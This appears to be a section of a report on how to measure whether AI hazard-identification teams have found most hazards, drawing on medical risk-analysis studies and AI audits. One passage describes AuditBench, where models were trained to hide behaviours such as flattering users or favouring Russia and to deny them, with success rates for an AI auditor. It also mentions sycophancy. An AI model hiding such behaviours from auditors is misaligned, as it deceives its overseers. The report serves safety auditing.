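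Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, including 12 that the first team also found. The first team has found half of the second team's hazards, which suggests it finds about half of all hazards. Since it found 30, the total should be about 60 (30 × 24 / 12). Together the teams found 42 (30 + 24 − 12), which leaves about 18 that neither has found.

Potts and colleagues used a version of this formula for their clinic, counting each partial match as half a match. They estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the workshops had found about 110. However, the estimate depends on what counts as the same risk, and the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first. Counting partial matches as full ones would have lowered the estimate to about 150, and ignoring them would have raised it to about 260.

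The formula works only if each team is equally likely to find any hazard, and if one team finding a hazard doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Teams of specialists violate both assumptions. If the first team consists of biologists and the second of intrusion specialists, they might have only 3 hazards in common, which would give an estimate of 240 even if the model had only 60 hazards and the teams had already found 51 of them. The estimate is also very unstable with so few matches, since one more would reduce it to 180 and one fewer would raise it to 360.

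Hazards that neither team can find cause the opposite error. Suppose there are 60 hazards that either team could find and another 40 that neither could, perhaps because they involve child development. The teams could still find 30 and 24 hazards with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 60 when the true total was 100.

This happened at the warfarin clinic. Both workshops' lists largely omitted communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, even though earlier investigations had identified it as a major problem. Both groups had worked from the same diagram, which covered only what the clinic controlled. The estimate of 190 therefore could not account for hazards outside that boundary, where Potts and colleagues thought the most serious risks probably were.

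With a mixed hazard team, both errors can occur at once and partly cancel out, so a plausible total can still be wrong. Capture–recapture is more useful for comparing two similar groups within one field. If two groups of virologists list few of the same hazards, they should keep looking. If their lists mostly overlap, they may have found most of the hazards, or they may have missed the same ones because they trained in the same way.

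### Planting known hazards

One way to test a team's coverage is to plant hazards and count how many it finds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with AI models in *AuditBench*. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic, trained 56 versions of a model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

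The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. Its success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. A detection rate therefore applies only to hazards like the planted ones. The researchers acknowledge that deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

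The investigator could have the right evidence and still misread it. In one case, summaries plainly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy. People have played similar games without knowing the answer. In one that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective.

A company could test a hazard team by giving it a detailed description of a fictional product with 20 planted hazards, some of which span more than one field. If the team found 16, its detection rate would be 80 per cent, but with only 20 hazards in the test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. If the team then found 40 hazards in a real model, and the model's hazards were as hard to find as the planted ones, the model would have about 50 in total, with a plausible range of 42 to 71.

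Real hazards are probably harder to find than planted ones, because people can plant only hazards they have already thought of. Even so, a test with planted hazards could show how much a virologist adds to a team. Searches found no reports of an AI company or government institute testing its hazard identification team this way.

### Comparing the log with published taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository contains more than 1,600 risks from published research, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For each subdomain, a team can either point to an entry in its log or explain why there is none. This takes little effort and should reveal whether the team has overlooked a whole subject. Relying on a single published framework would be riskier, because *The AI risk repository* (2024) found that the average document it drew on covered only 67 per cent of the seven domains.

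Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework with the repository and found that the framework did not prioritise 21 of the 24 subdomains for evaluation. OpenAI may still have considered them, because the framework deliberately concentrates on severe harm and is only one part of the company's safety work. But the comparison shows which subjects an outsider should ask to see other evidence about.

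A subdomain can also look covered when much of it isn't. OpenAI prioritised three subdomains, including one that spans cyberattacks and weapons, yet Coggins and colleagues found no request to evaluate whether a model could help develop high-yield explosives. Hazards between fields are even easier to miss. A log with separate entries for manipulation and biological weapons could still omit the earlier example of a model that wins over employees who check orders.

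Taxonomies themselves have gaps. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) used reported incidents to extend a taxonomy of measures for reducing AI risks, adding four categories and nine subcategories. Taxonomies of hazards probably have similar gaps.

Searches found no developer that had published a comparison of its own hazard log with the MIT repository, though NVIDIA's literature check of its frontier risks was similar.

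### Testing the log against incidents

Shebl and colleagues checked the two antibiotic teams' lists against the trust's incident reports from the previous three years. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. The teams could have found this problem by reading the trust's records before they started.

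An AI company could save a dated copy of its log and wait a year. Someone who hadn't written the log would then check whether each new incident matched an entry in the saved copy. There is plenty of material, since *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026. The reviewer would need a strict rule for what counts as a match, because an entry such as "misuse" would match almost anything. One reasonable rule is to count an entry only if it was specific enough that someone could have designed a test from it.

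The misses could also help the team decide whom to recruit. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a classification that records whether a person or an AI caused a problem, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. If most of the misses were unintentional harms to users after release, the team might need more social scientists.

The closest study in AI, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), looks at what whole professions worry about. It compares the risks that developers listed in their models' documentation with those in the MIT repository and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The table gives each category's share of each source.

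| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of the incidents, which suggests that developers in particular give too little attention to deliberate misuse. The percentages don't measure coverage directly, because one precise entry about fraud may be more useful than twenty vague ones. Many developers had also copied their lists of risks from one another.

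Incidents are a biased sample of hazards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that databases built from voluntary reports may favour events that attract attention over the most likely or most severe ones. Rao and colleagues note that slow harms to society are also less likely to make the news. And if no serious biological incident happened during the year, the team would get no credit on the test for its virologist's work, however good it was.

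The test can also overstate coverage. After the GPT-4o update, a log that merely mentioned sycophancy would have passed, although OpenAI had no evaluation for it. A reviewer should therefore also check whether each hazard had an owner and whether that person acted on it.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) classifies failures of AI agents using a published list of mechanisms, marks incidents that fall outside the list, and uses the records to find gaps in sets of tests. Searches found no developer or institute that had published a score for how well its hazard log covered later incidents.

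### Asking an outside team to repeat the work

A repeat analysis by a second team is probably the most valuable of the four checks, because that team might find hazards that nobody else has thought of, not even the people who plant hazards or write taxonomies. The second team needs different backgrounds from the first and equally good access to the model, and it should not see the first team's log until it has finished its own.

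A group that checks the team's coverage should also decide for itself what to examine. At the warfarin clinic, two separate groups overlooked the same problems because they worked from the same diagram. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports similar criticisms of companies' own red teaming, including that testers know too much in advance and rely on the developer's categories of harm.

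When the logs are compared, the reason for each miss is more useful than the number of misses. If the first team had nobody from the relevant field, the company should recruit someone. If the hazard was out of scope, the company should reconsider the scope. Potts and colleagues recommend recording out-of-scope concerns and reviewing them regularly. The FMEA group at the clinic discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left the subject off the final list because it didn't fit the method.

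The UK's AI Security Institute hired SaferAI under a £63,542.92 contract to review its risk assessment methods (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, 2025). Such a review can find a weak procedure, but it is less than a repeat analysis because it need not involve searching for the hazards again. According to the contract notice, there was only one bid and, for technical reasons, no competition for the work, so finding a second qualified team may be harder than paying for one.

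Repeat analyses seem to be uncommon even in medicine. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of the 62 studies reviewed used only one method. Searches found no AI developer or institute that had reported having a second team repeat its hazard identification from the beginning.

### What a safety case could claim

Some safety cases rely on tests that found no harmful behaviour as evidence that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong this evidence is. Suppose a model either never gives a particular harmful answer or gives it once in 100 requests. If 1,000 independent tests produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model has the problem fall by a factor of about 23,000 (1 / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If the problem would instead appear once in a million requests, the same result reduces the odds by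 only 0.1 per cent.

Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many tests. Even a large enough set covers only harms that someone has already defined, so a safety case also needs evidence about the search for hazards.

| Evidence | What it could support | What it could not support |
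|---|---|---|
| Record of who searched, for how long and with what access | Qualified people looked for hazards in the named fields | No other field mattered |
| Planted hazards | The team finds about 80% of hazards like those planted | The team finds 80% of all hazards |
| Taxonomy comparison | The log covers each published category or explains its absence | The log contains every hazard within or between categories |
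| Test against incidents | The log anticipated a stated share of reported incidents | The log would anticipate the same share of catastrophes |
| Repeat analysis | A separate team found no further serious hazard | No further serious hazard exists |

None of this evidence could show that a model has no other way to cause serious harm. A company could more honestly claim that named specialists searched for hazards in stated fields and found a measured share of the planted ones, and that a separate team found nothing serious to add. It should also list the subjects that nobody on either team knew well.

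How much evidence is enough depends partly on whether the company can reverse its decision. If it can withdraw a chatbot update within a day, it can accept more doubt about coverage, provided somebody is watching for problems. It can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a repeat analysis should come before their release.
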